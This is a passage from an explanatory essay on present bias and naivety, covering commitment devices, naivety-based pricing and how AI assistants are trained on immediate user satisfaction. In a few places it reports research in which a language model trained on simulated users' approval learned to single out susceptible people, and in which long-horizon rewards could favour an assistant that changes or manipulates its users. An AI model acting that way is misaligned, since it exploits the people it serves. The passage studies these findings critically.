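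People in this study misjudged their past use, so the study does not directly measure naivety. But someone who does not know how she used an assistant last month is likely to have trouble predicting how she will use it next month. Even with a perfect memory, she might underestimate her future use, because the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year.

### Liking an assistant less and missing it more

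An assistant might also change what a person wants from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user.

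After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warmer versions lost roughly 3 points as people tired of them, and the colder versions gained slightly more than that as people grew to like them.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew in every group, but faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The warmer versions also raised participants' interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

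Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. The share was about 4 percentage points higher among people who talked to a warm version than among those who talked to a cold one, so most people who showed this pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

A company could profit from this pattern if a delightful first conversation led someone to expect too much and growing attachment then kept them paying. The trial shows that both changes can happen, but not that people fail to foresee them. It also cannot show whether people who feel more attached later use the AI more, because the researchers set the conversation schedule.

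Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did track what people did afterwards. They assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people who replied from the chatbot group (22%) said they had kept using it, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) said they had kept playing. Only 6 people were still using the chatbot at that point, compared with 26 who were still playing the games.

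This is good evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot does not hook the average person. It is less informative about people who seek one out, since these participants did not choose the chatbot and were paid to use it. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because a chatbot could be habit-forming even if it is less so than Wordle. The two trials are compatible if many people feel a little sad to lose an AI but few miss it enough to go back.

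A few people do become strongly attached. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI planned to shut it down. OpenAI said it had taken some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. This choice respects people's present wishes, but the earlier model may have partly shaped those wishes. A company that trains each new model to satisfy them could strengthen an attachment that users never expected to form.

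### Should models learn from immediate satisfaction?

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that developers rely too much on what users like in the moment. They reason that users notice the benefits of an answer immediately, such as relief or a finished task, and rate it accordingly. The harms may appear only after months of use, when no single answer is clearly to blame. Training on ratings therefore favors answers that feel good even if repeated use does harm. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. A doctor rating each answer as it arrived would have had no reason to give it a low rating.

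Kirk and colleagues' results support part of this argument. A developer who compared the warm and cold versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people would prefer the warm ones a month later. But the warm versions were still rated higher after twenty conversations, so waiting for later ratings would have led to the same choice. Measures of health showed no clear difference between the versions, so they would not have helped the developer choose either. Even an expensive month-long trial might therefore not give a developer a better training signal.

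The best reply to Denton and colleagues rests on this difficulty. Users provide plenty of immediate feedback, while long-term outcomes are slow and expensive to measure and depend on much else in a person's life besides the assistant. Following people for months could also invade their privacy. Someone must also decide which outcomes count as good, and an assistant that overrides users' requests on that basis may be paternalistic. When a user asks for a document to be summarized or a program to be fixed, her immediate judgment is usually good enough.

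Denton and colleagues acknowledge the problems of measurement and paternalism, and do not propose replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Anderson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies keep the usual training for most purposes but offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being in personal matters. Users could choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. This answers much of the worry about paternalism, but it helps naive people less, because they may see no reason to turn the mode on.

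A longer horizon could also make matters worse, because Carroll and colleagues' result implies that it can reward an assistant for changing its users. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, but their attempts to train over up to ten steps were too unstable to show this.

The choice of what to reward therefore matters at least as much as how far ahead the model looks. Denton and colleagues draw this lesson from recommender systems, where companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether users stayed. Suppose an assistant can either teach someone to write her own job applications or write each one for her. If its reward depends on whether she is still a customer in a year, it has a reason to keep writing them. Rewarding it for her ability to write a good application without help would give it a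 reason to teach her, even though she may then cancel her subscription.

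## Telling a naive user from a satisfied one

Three people each watch an average of 14 videos per visit to the same app. The first enjoys all 14. The second enjoys the first five, then watches nine more on impulse. She expected to do this, and those five are good enough to make the visit worthwhile. The third also watches nine on impulse, but expected to watch only one that way. The table applies Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas to these people, valuing the time each video takes at 1. A video the viewer wants is worth 3 to the second person and 2 to the others.

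| Viewer | Videos wanted | Videos expected | Videos watched | Gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 14 | 14 | 14 | +14 |
| Foresees her weakness | 5 | 14 | 14 | +1 |
| Naive | 5 | 6 | 14 | −4 |

These people need different treatment. A strict limit on visits would protect the naive viewer but spoil the satisfied one's evening. The first two would learn nothing new from a message giving the true average of 14, but the naive viewer would stay away if she believed it.

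The platform records only how many videos each viewer watches. The two impulsive viewers have exactly the same mix of long and short visits, so this record can't distinguish them. The satisfied viewer's mix differs slightly. About 7% of her visits end after one video, compared with 2% of theirs, because she leaves as soon as she has had enough. But only an observer who already knew how people's interest fades could use this difference to identify her.

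### Inferring preferences from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards and an algorithm works out how to act. An inverse algorithm starts from the actions and looks for rewards that would explain them.

Inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Researchers usually assume that people plan well but make random slips, which become rarer as more is at stake. For example, a person might choose the better of two options 73% of the time if the options' values differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. On this assumption, a smoker who lights up every day but wishes she could quit would appear to like smoking.

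*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that allows for systematic mistakes as well as random ones. The program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and tendency to make random errors, and who may be time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. It calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each explanation is.

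In one of their examples, a woman looking for lunch can go to a vegetarian cafe or to either of two identical doughnut shops. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes the farther doughnut shop, and she goes in. A consistent planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the closer shop, and one who wanted the cafe would have kept walking.

Naivety could explain her route, as in this example. Suppose she divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. A doughnut gives her a pleasure of 10 when she arrives and a discomfort of 6 one step later. Lunch at the cafe gives her nothing on arrival and a benefit of 16 one step later. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps from her starting point, the one on her route is 4, and the cafe is 6.

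| Destination | Value at the start | Value at the door of the shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | |
| Doughnut shop on her route | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 10 − 6/2 = 7 |
| Cafe | 16/8 = 2 | 16/4 = 4 |

She sets off for the cafe and ends up with a doughnut. An observer who knew her discounting and how she felt about doughnuts could infer the benefit of the cafe to her. It must be above 10.4, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and below 28, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop on her route. If delay is ignored, a doughnut is worth only 10 − 6 = 4 to her, so she prefers the cafe by the long-run standard.

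A sophisticated person with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the temptation. If the detour adds two steps, the cafe is worth 16/10 = 1.6 at the start, which is still more than 1.3. If there is no detour, she knows she would give in, so she goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop. She then behaves like someone who simply prefers doughnuts. In the coupon example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, foresight likewise led a person to give in sooner.

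Evans and colleagues also gave their program a record of three lunch trips by one person. Two ended at a doughnut shop and one at the cafe, after a detour. The program put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 59%, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought she preferred it. A model without time inconsistency would infer that she preferred doughnuts and treat the detour as a mistake.

That is a modest success. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Their agreement with the program also cannot show that the program was right, because the diner was imaginary. In another experiment, the judges did not know whether the diner had accurate information about the restaurants, and they explained her route by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation. The program also rated those explanations higher.

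### What unlimited data cannot settle

Skalse and Abate prove that no number of observed lunches would remove the uncertainty, even if the observer knew exactly how the person discounts and whether she is naive or sophisticated.

Suppose someone with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 chooses each night between watching another episode, which she enjoys at once, and going to bed, which benefits her the next day. Two quite different sets of values would make her behave the same way.

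| | Value of the episode | Value of going to bed | How they compare at night | What a consistent planner would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted viewer | 6 | 10 | 6 against 5 | Go to bed |
| Satisfied viewer | 1 | 0 | 1 against 0 | Watch |

At night, the episode is ahead by 1 in both cases. With the random slips described above, both viewers watch on 73% of nights, so more nights of data would not help an observer tell them apart. The table's second row is the first with 5 subtracted from the immediate reward and 10 from the delayed one. Because she gives the delayed reward half weight, the two changes cancel out for her, but not for a consistent planner.

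Skalse and Abate's theorem generalizes this trick to any setting that ends after a limited number of steps and where a person's choices affect what situation she faces next. Whatever her rewards are, replacing them with some other set would leave her behavior exactly the same but change how an exponential discounter acts. The only exception is when she and the exponential discounter give the same weight to a reward one step away.

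The theorem allows any rewards, however implausible. An observer who is sure that everyone values sleep could reject the rewards assigned to the satisfied viewer. Evans and colleagues make progress partly because they restrict the tastes they allow in their program. But these assumptions can be wrong for a particular person, and more observations of the same choice would not reveal the mistake.

The theorem also concerns behavior in a single setting, so observing a choice with different timing can help tell the two viewers apart. Suppose the viewer makes a binding decision in the morning about that night. Both rewards are then in the future, so both get half weight. The tempted viewer compares 3 with 5 and chooses the episode only 12% of the time, while the satisfied viewer compares 0.5 with 0 and chooses it 62% of the time. Skalse and Abate point to earlier work that combines data from several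 environments to narrow down a person's rewards, although that work assumes exponential discounting.

Even someone who changes their mind between morning and night may have done so for another reason, such as learning that the episode is unusually good. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) cite a result by Strack and Taubinsky that when people only rank options, once in advance and once at the time, several accounts of what they learned in between can fit the same choices. It helps to measure how strongly they prefer one option, for example in money.

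A choice made in the morning about that night can reveal present bias but not naivety, because naive and sophisticated viewers would both choose to go to bed. Telling them apart requires asking what they expect to do if the choice is left open.

### Comparing a forecast with what happens

A simple model shows how forecasts can measure both β and β̂. Suppose a worker can do tedious tasks on Saturday for 40 units of pay each, which she will receive the following week. Doing e tasks is as bad for her as losing e²/2. On Monday, both the work and the pay are in the future, so β cancels out and she wants to do 40 tasks. On Saturday the work is immediate, so she maximizes β × 40e − e²/2 and does 40β tasks. If someone asks her on Monday how many she will do, she says 40β̂. Therefore

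β = tasks done / tasks wanted in advance

β̂ = tasks forecast / tasks wanted in advance

If a person wants to do 40 tasks, forecasts 38 and does 32, her β is 0.8 and her β̂ is 0.95. She anticipates 0.05 of her 0.20 bias, or a quarter of it.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin took such measurements from 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias, so their β̂ was at least 0.96. According to Cerrone and colleagues, the study's direct estimates of β̂ were 1.00 to 1.01, which would mean complete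 naivety.

Cerrone and colleagues found more foresight in a three-day online experiment. They estimated β for effort at 0.70 to 0.79 and β̂ at 0.80 to 0.88, so participants seemed to understand about 60% of their bias. But with only 80 people in the main sample, these estimates cannot rule out either full sophistication or complete naivety. Participants may also have found it easier to predict their choices a day ahead than a week ahead.

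Whether people appear naive also depends on modeling assumptions. Augenblick and Rabin assumed that people are equally present-biased about work and money, but Cerrone and colleagues found little present bias about money. When Cerrone and colleagues applied the equal-bias assumption to their own data, they got a β of 0.71 and a β̂ of 0.74, so the same participants would seem to understand 90% of their bias.

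These figures are averages, and estimates for individuals are much less reliable. Each participant in Cerrone and colleagues' study made 30 choices and 15 predictions, but the individual estimates of β still ranged from below 0.1 to well above 1. An app would need better data to diagnose one user.

The timing of the question also matters. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted to do 4% to 12% fewer tasks if they chose just after working instead of just before. This projection bias had about as large an effect as present bias. In *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) varied people's state at the time of choice but kept the delays the same, and found that the estimated time preference could differ by up to 44%. A user might therefore forecast tomorrow's viewing differently at breakfast than after a long evening of videos.

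Laboratory choices may also be less tempting than real ones. Cerrone and colleagues carried out only one of up to 15 choices for each day, picked at random. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when people were certain that their choice would take effect. In everyday life, β may therefore be lower than many experiments suggest, and a β̂ measured in the laboratory may not apply.

A user who agrees that people scroll for too long may still be naive about her own scrolling, so asking her about people in general can't replace asking about herself. The economist Fedyk found that participants in a similar work experiment expected others to be present-biased but were virtually unaware of their own bias.

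### Paid forecasts and chance errors

Researchers often pay for accurate forecasts so that people will think before they answer, but the payment can change the behavior they are trying to predict. The worker who forecast 38 tasks would normally do 32. On Saturday, doing 38 lowers her satisfaction by only 18, because the last few tasks are just slightly worse than stopping. She gives a weight of 0.8 to an accuracy bonus that arrives with her wages, so any bonus above 22.5 is enough to make her do 38. That is less than 2% of the 1,280 she would earn for 32 tasks. The researcher would then estimate both β and β̂ at 0.95 and conclude that she was sophisticated.

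A sophisticated worker could use the bonus to control herself. If it is above 40, she can forecast 40 tasks on Monday, knowing that the bonus will make her do them on Saturday. She would then appear to have no present bias.

Cerrone and colleagues kept their bonus small for this reason. They paid 20 pence if one randomly chosen forecast was within two jobs of the actual choice, and 87% of forecasts were that close. Unlike Augenblick and Rabin, they did not remind participants of their forecasts before the final choice. A reminder may encourage people to do what they said they would, but that would make them look more sophisticated than they are, so it cannot explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so much naivety.

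A wrong forecast also does not prove that someone is naive, because she may have stayed on the app for a reason she could not foresee, such as a friend sending her a video. Suppose such events make a person's nightly viewing vary with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and naivety makes her forecasts too low by an average of 10 minutes. An observer would need about 64 nights to distinguish this error from chance by the usual statistical standard. If the average error were 6 minutes, as in the screen-time experiment, it would take almost 180 nights, and the feed or her habits might change in that time.

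### What a seller does with the diagnosis

A seller also benefits from knowing why a customer uses a service heavily. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, describe a bank without competitors. Every customer values a basic account at $3, and neither accounts nor overdrafts cost the bank anything. Some customers overdraw by $2 more than the others at any given fee. These heavier users may find overdrafts convenient, or they may mistime their payments and get nothing from the extra borrowing.

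Suppose a quarter of customers are heavy users. If the bank can't identify them, it charges everyone about $4.13 for the account and 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, whatever the reason for the heavy use. If it can, the reason makes a large difference.

| Why heavy users overdraw | Their new account fee | Their new fee per dollar overdrawn | Change in a heavy user's gain | Change in total gain per customer, including profit |
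|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | $11 | $0 | From $5 to $0 | From $6.38 to $6.50 |
| Unforeseen mistakes | $3 | $2 | From −$1 to −$4 | From $4.88 to $4.50 |

A customer who values overdrafts will pay for them in advance, so the bank makes them free and charges her $11 for the account. A naive customer will not pay in advance for overdrafts she does not expect to use, so the bank charges her the $3 the account is worth to her, and she then pays another $4 for overdrafts. Both customers overdraw, but the bank earns most by pricing their accounts in opposite ways. It would earn $4 less from the first customer if it gave her the naive customer's prices, and the naive customer would turn down an $11 account.

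Competition does not solve the problem in this example. If banks make no profit but can identify naive customers, those customers' gain falls from about $4.13 to $3, and sophisticated customers' gain falls from about $5.13 to $5. Sophisticated customers lose their subsidy, and the higher overdraft fee discourages naive customers from overdrawing even when it would be worthwhile.

Sorting customers is not always so harmful. In the printer example, naive buyers would lose nothing if firms could recognize them, while sophisticated buyers would lose their subsidy of 2 but no longer waste effort. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that perfect sorting maximizes total welfare when the only waste comes from sophisticated customers avoiding a charge. It doesn't change total welfare when the only waste comes from naive customers, as when they buy useless extras for a new car. They expect sorting to lower total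 welfare in credit markets, because lenders would lend even more to people they think are naive. In each case, any gain for some people comes with a loss for others.

A seller can also profit from information that is too weak to show whether any particular customer is naive. Suppose the bank can only divide its customers into two equal groups, one 40% naive and the other 10%. It would charge 80 cents per dollar overdrawn in the first group and 20 cents in the second. Its average profit would rise from about $5.13 to $5.17 per customer, although most people in both groups are sophisticated.

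Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of such targeting is limited. They cite one study in which lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated populations, and another in which credit card companies offered less educated people low introductory rates combined with high late fees. Both findings are consistent with targeting naivety, but education is only a rough indicator of whether someone can predict her own borrowing. At the European newspaper, predicting naivety barely improved the choice of offer. But the language model trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out susceptible people without anyone measuring their β̂.

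Information that helps protect a person can also help a seller exploit her. An app might ask users how long they plan to stay so that it can remind them later, but the company could also use their answers to identify the users whose forecasts are most often wrong. Requiring consent for such use may not help. Heidhues and Kőszegi report in ongoing work that naive customers agree too easily because they do not realize how a firm will use the information.

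If the bank warned a naive customer and she stopped making mistakes, it would earn $5 from her instead of $7. She would be $4 better off, so in principle she could pay the bank for its lost profit and still gain. But she does not expect to overdraw, so she sees no reason to pay for a warning.

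## Whether commitment devices protect naive people

A naive bank customer who would not pay for a warning about overdrafts would not ask the bank to cap them either. A cap would be a commitment device, an arrangement she makes in advance that removes a later option or makes it harder or more expensive to choose. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) gave the example of promising three colleagues $1,000 each if a paper draft is not finished by Friday night. Blocking websites and deleting a distracting app are more ordinary examples. Laibson also noted that, all else equal, naive people prefer freedom. They therefore see less reason than other people to use a commitment device, even though they need one more.

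### How large a penalty to choose

Suppose a task takes an effort of 10 on the day and brings a benefit of 16 later. In advance, a person with β = 0.5 wants to do it, but on the day it is worth −10 + 8 = −2 to her, so she skips it. A penalty of more than 2, charged on the spot, would make her do it. The penalty she chooses depends on her forecast of β.

| Forecast β̂ | Value she expects the task to have on the day | Penalty she takes | What she does | Result (long-run standard) |
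|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | +6 | None | Skips | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1.2 | None | Skips | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | Skips and pays | −0.5 |
| 0.51 | −1.84 | 1.9 | Skips and pays | −1.9 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | −2 | 2.1 | Does the task | +6 |

Anyone with a β̂ above 0.625 expects to do the task unaided and takes no commitment device. Someone with a β̂ of 0.6 knows she needs help but thinks a penalty of 0.5 is enough. She skips the task anyway and incurs the penalty, so she ends up worse off than a fully naive person, who faces no penalty. Someone with a β̂ of 0.51 loses even more, because she takes a larger penalty that is still slightly too small to make her do the task.

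She could protect herself by choosing a penalty of 100, which would cost her nothing if she were certain to do the task. But if there is a 10% chance that she will be ill on the day and have to pay anyway, the penalty costs her 10 on average, which is more than the task is worth.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) models this kind of uncertainty and proves that people choose the smallest penalty they believe will work. In the example, the person with a β̂ of 0.6 thinks that raising her penalty from 0.5 to 2.1 would make her lose another 0.16 on average, because she would owe the penalty if she were ill. She therefore chooses the smaller penalty, which doesn't work, and she loses 0.5 for certain instead of gaining 5.19 on average.

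Uncertainty can also deter people who forecast themselves perfectly from taking up commitment contracts. Suppose the effort of going to the gym is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the benefit is 0.8, and β and β̂ are both 0.8. Without a contract, the person goes when the effort is below 0.64 and gains about 0.307 a day on average. A penalty large enough to make her go every day would lower this to 0.3, because she would also go on days when the effort exceeds the benefit. A smaller penalty would not help either, because she would still skip some days and pay for them. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, similarly finds that the perceived costs of commitment often outweigh the perceived benefits. This may partly answer Strotz's puzzle about why people do not precommit more often.

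Underestimating one's self-control is safer than overestimating it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies people trying to complete a task with many steps at the lowest cost. If someone has β = 1/2 and knows this, her cost is at most twice the lowest possible. If she believes her β is 1/3, her cost is at most three times the lowest possible. But if she believes it is even slightly above 1/2, her cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task, as it can for a fully naive person. A person choosing a penalty should therefore leave a margin for error, but a naive person doesn't know she needs one.

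### People who commit to both more and less

Despite these reasons to refuse, many people accept commitment contracts when researchers offer them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether accepting one shows that a person understands their own self-control problems. They studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. On average, members expected to make 11.5 visits in the next four weeks, but without any incentive they made 7.2.

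The researchers offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if she made at least 12 visits in four weeks. Someone without a self-control problem has no reason to choose the second option, which never pays more and may pay nothing. Yet 49% chose it, as did 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* times than the target, and about 30% accepted. Among people who took a contract to go more, nearly half also took the contract to go less at the same threshold. Nobody could need both to overcome weak self-control. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth or tend to say yes to offers. Even random mistakes can make a contract look more popular than it is. If 5% of people want it and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option, about 14%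 will take it.

Some members knew they had a problem. When the researchers asked what a payment of $1 per visit would be worth to them, members valued it at $18.30 on average, although they expected to make only about 13 visits and so earn about $13. This suggests that they would pay for the extra motivation. But the more members overestimated their attendance, the more likely they were to take a contract to go more often, so the contracts tended to attract people who were likely to fail.

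Teaching people about their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers showed a random half of members a graph of their past visits. In later rounds, they added that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This fuller version lowered the estimated β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, still above the true β of about 0.55. Members who received it valued being paid per visit more, but fewer of them took contracts to visit more often. They had learned both that they needed help and that they might miss the target and lose $80.

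The contracts got people to exercise more. Among members who wanted the 12-visit contract, those randomly assigned to it made an average of 3.51 more visits than they would have without it. But 35% of the people who took it missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, judged by people's long-run preferences, the contracts left those who took them worse off by an average of $7.91 with a target of 8 visits, $18.69 with 12 and $10.51 with 16.

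Carrera and colleagues give two reasons for these losses. Many people missed the target and lost the money. Others put off their visits until late in the month, then had to go even on days when it took great effort. Offering everyone $1.90 per visit would have raised average attendance by the same amount without concentrating visits at the end of the month.

The dollar estimates depend on the researchers' model and on the long-run standard, and they apply to one gym and one kind of contract. People may also choose better with practice. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers in which demand for commitment became related to time inconsistency only after workers had used the contracts repeatedly.

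### Savings that lock and savings plans that fine

John's field experiment in the Philippines comes closer to the penalty example, because savers chose their own penalties. A bank offered a randomly chosen half of 913 people in low-income areas an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two. Savers who fell three deposits behind had to pay their penalty to charity. The penalty had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals.

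Of the people who received the offer, 27% opened an account, and 80% of those chose the lowest penalty. Of the account holders, 55% defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Yet the offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, while people in the control group saved 27. An account can therefore look successful on average even though most of its customers lose money on it.

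Bad luck, such as illness or lost income, does not easily explain the defaults, because it would have spread them over the months of the plan. Instead, most savers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Some may have opened an account only because a marketer talked them into it, a possibility John also considers.

John also estimated people's awareness of their present bias by asking how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant evenings over two years, and how they would be tempted to. Among people whose other choices showed present bias, those who expected more temptation were less likely to open the account. If they opened one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the theory, although a question about restaurants is a rough measure of whether someone can foresee missing a savings deposit.

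In an earlier experiment at another Philippine bank, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a simpler device, an account that locked customers' savings until a date or an amount they chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, and 28% of the 710 existing or former customers who were offered it opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos. John offered the same kind of account to another quarter of the 913 people, and it raised savings by 148 pesos, about a third as much as the account with required deposits.

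Savers could not change the terms after opening the account, and the bank allowed exceptions only for people who could document a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. To use this device, a saver needs only to suspect that she might spend the money, not to forecast her β. If she locks it until a date in December and never deposits again, she gets her opening deposit back on that date with interest.

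However, a lock protects only money that has been deposited. John reports that half of the savers in the earlier experiment never made a second deposit. Locking savings until they reach a certain *amount* is riskier, because a saver who stops depositing cannot get her money back. Only 6 of the 62 people who chose this version reached their goal within a year.

John collected results from other studies of commitment, some of which appear below with those from the two banks.

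| Device | Took it when offered | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a date or an amount | 28% | 10% of those who set an amount, within a year | Savings stay locked |
| Regular deposits with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Savings that smokers lose if they fail a nicotine test | 11% | 34% | The savings |
| Bets on losing weight | Not known | 20% | $143 on average |
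| Pledge not to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Work targets for data-entry staff | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

The data-entry workers did so well partly because they set themselves cautious targets and had a lot to lose. A device can do some good even when few of its users succeed. The offer to smokers raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points, though two thirds of those who accepted it lost their savings. None of the studies shows that a device helps fully naive people, since they would sign up only by mistake or under persuasion.

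### Limits that people can loosen

Software makes limits easy to set, but users can usually remove them just as easily. In *Digital Addiction*, most people who could set limits on their own apps kept using the limits, and their app use fell by 16%. Users of HabitLab, a free browser extension for cutting time online, were less likely to keep using it.

HabitLab's measures range from a timer at the top of the page to a countdown that closes it. The stricter ones shorten visits more. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) reports that the median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no measure, 185 with an easy one and 135 with a hard one. The extension regularly asked people how strict it should be on the current visit. Most chose some restriction at first, but among the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times, 73% chose none by the 200th answer.

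In a later study of 644 users, the extension also let people keep their choice for an hour, a day or a week, or be asked again on the next visit. The most common combination was to choose no restriction and to be asked again next time. These users could have silenced the question for a week, so they seem to have expected to choose a stricter setting soon, but they rarely did. Assuming that each person would repeat her last choice predicted the next one correctly about 95% of the time, even if the extension asked only once a day.

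This looks like naive postponement, but Kovacs and colleagues did not ask people to forecast their choices. They point out that some users may have liked the question as a reminder. Others may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and no longer needed it, or found that the measures stopped working. Only the first of these three explanations would explain why people kept asking for the question.

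When an override takes effect can matter more than how much effort it requires. Suppose a limit blocks a video session that, like Alice's fast-food order, is worth +2 to the user at that moment but −3 when she considers it a day ahead. If she can override the limit immediately, she will do so whenever the effort is less than 2. If any change takes effect only the next day, she leaves the limit in place. This delay works whatever her β and β̂ are, although a fully naive user still has no reason to set the limit. The delay also prevents sensible exceptions, such as watching a lecture she needs tonight.

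AI tools might recognize such exceptions. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a user what she intends to do, then checks every two seconds whether her screen matches that intention. It can allow a lecture on YouTube while treating other videos as a distraction. This would have helped one person interviewed for the paper, who had to turn off a blocker to study English on YouTube and then got distracted.

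In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with a simple reminder of their intention. A language model estimated these percentages, but participants also reported better focus with the assistant. However, the assistant only sends polite notifications, which users can dismiss. Users must also start each session themselves and can end it at any time.

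A tool that can distinguish a lecture from a distraction could reasonably be much stricter, because it would less often block something the user has good reason to do. Choi and colleagues did not test a strict version. The people they interviewed preferred notifications to blocking, but that preference is hard to interpret because a naive person would also prefer notifications.

### Who supplies the device

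The devices discussed so far differ in who runs them and in how easily the user can get out of them.

| Device | Run by | How the user can loosen it | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | Bank | Prove an emergency or a move | Paperwork |
| Account with required deposits | Bank | Stop depositing | The penalty |
| HabitLab | Third party | Choose no restriction for this visit | Typically under two seconds |
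| Intention assistant | AI tool | Dismiss the notification or end the session | Almost nothing |
| Break prompt | Platform | Keep scrolling, or never turn the prompts on | Nothing |

A platform that earns money from use can gain by offering a commitment device that fails. The sophisticated app user in the earlier example stays away because each visit would bring five videos she wants and nine she doesn't, for a net loss of 4. If the app offers a limit that she expects to stop her after one unwanted video, a visit seems to be worth 5 − 1 = +4, so she comes back. If the limit works, she gains 4 and the app gets six views it would otherwise have lost. If she overrides it every time, she loses 4 and the app gets 14 views. In that case, she predicted the feed's pull correctly and was naive only about the limit. The platform has a reason to offer a limit she trusts, but it gains most if the limit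 fails and she is slow to notice.

Platforms can also use breaks to increase engagement. Most large platforms offer to remind people to take breaks, but users have to set up the reminders themselves. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the platform learn when to suggest breaks. In their model, heavy use wears out a person's interest and a break restores it, so a well-timed break can increase how often she uses the system in the long run. In simulations based on real film ratings, their method raised engagement by about 6%.

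Saig and Rosenfeld argue that sustained engagement depends on users' well-being, and a break that prevents burnout may well be good for both the user and the platform. But their method suggests breaks only to people who are predicted to use the system more as a result, so it is not designed to help someone who would be better off closing the app for the night and using it less from then on. The results come from simulated users, so they do not show whether real people would take the breaks.

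A third party has no stake in how many videos people watch, but it may have other conflicts of interest. If it charges a monthly fee for a website blocker, it can profit, as the gym does, from people who pay but never turn the blocker on. If it keeps the penalties when customers fail, it gains from setting targets they will miss. The bank in John's study gave the penalties to charity, partly because local people distrusted banks.

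Even the developer of a free tool has a reason to weaken it if the only goal is to keep users. People who uninstall HabitLab often complain that its measures do not match the level of difficulty they want. A developer who judged the tool by how many people kept it would follow users' latest choices, and most long-term users last chose no restriction at all. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a bank may not offer commitment accounts if it thinks most of its customers are naive or have no self-control problem.

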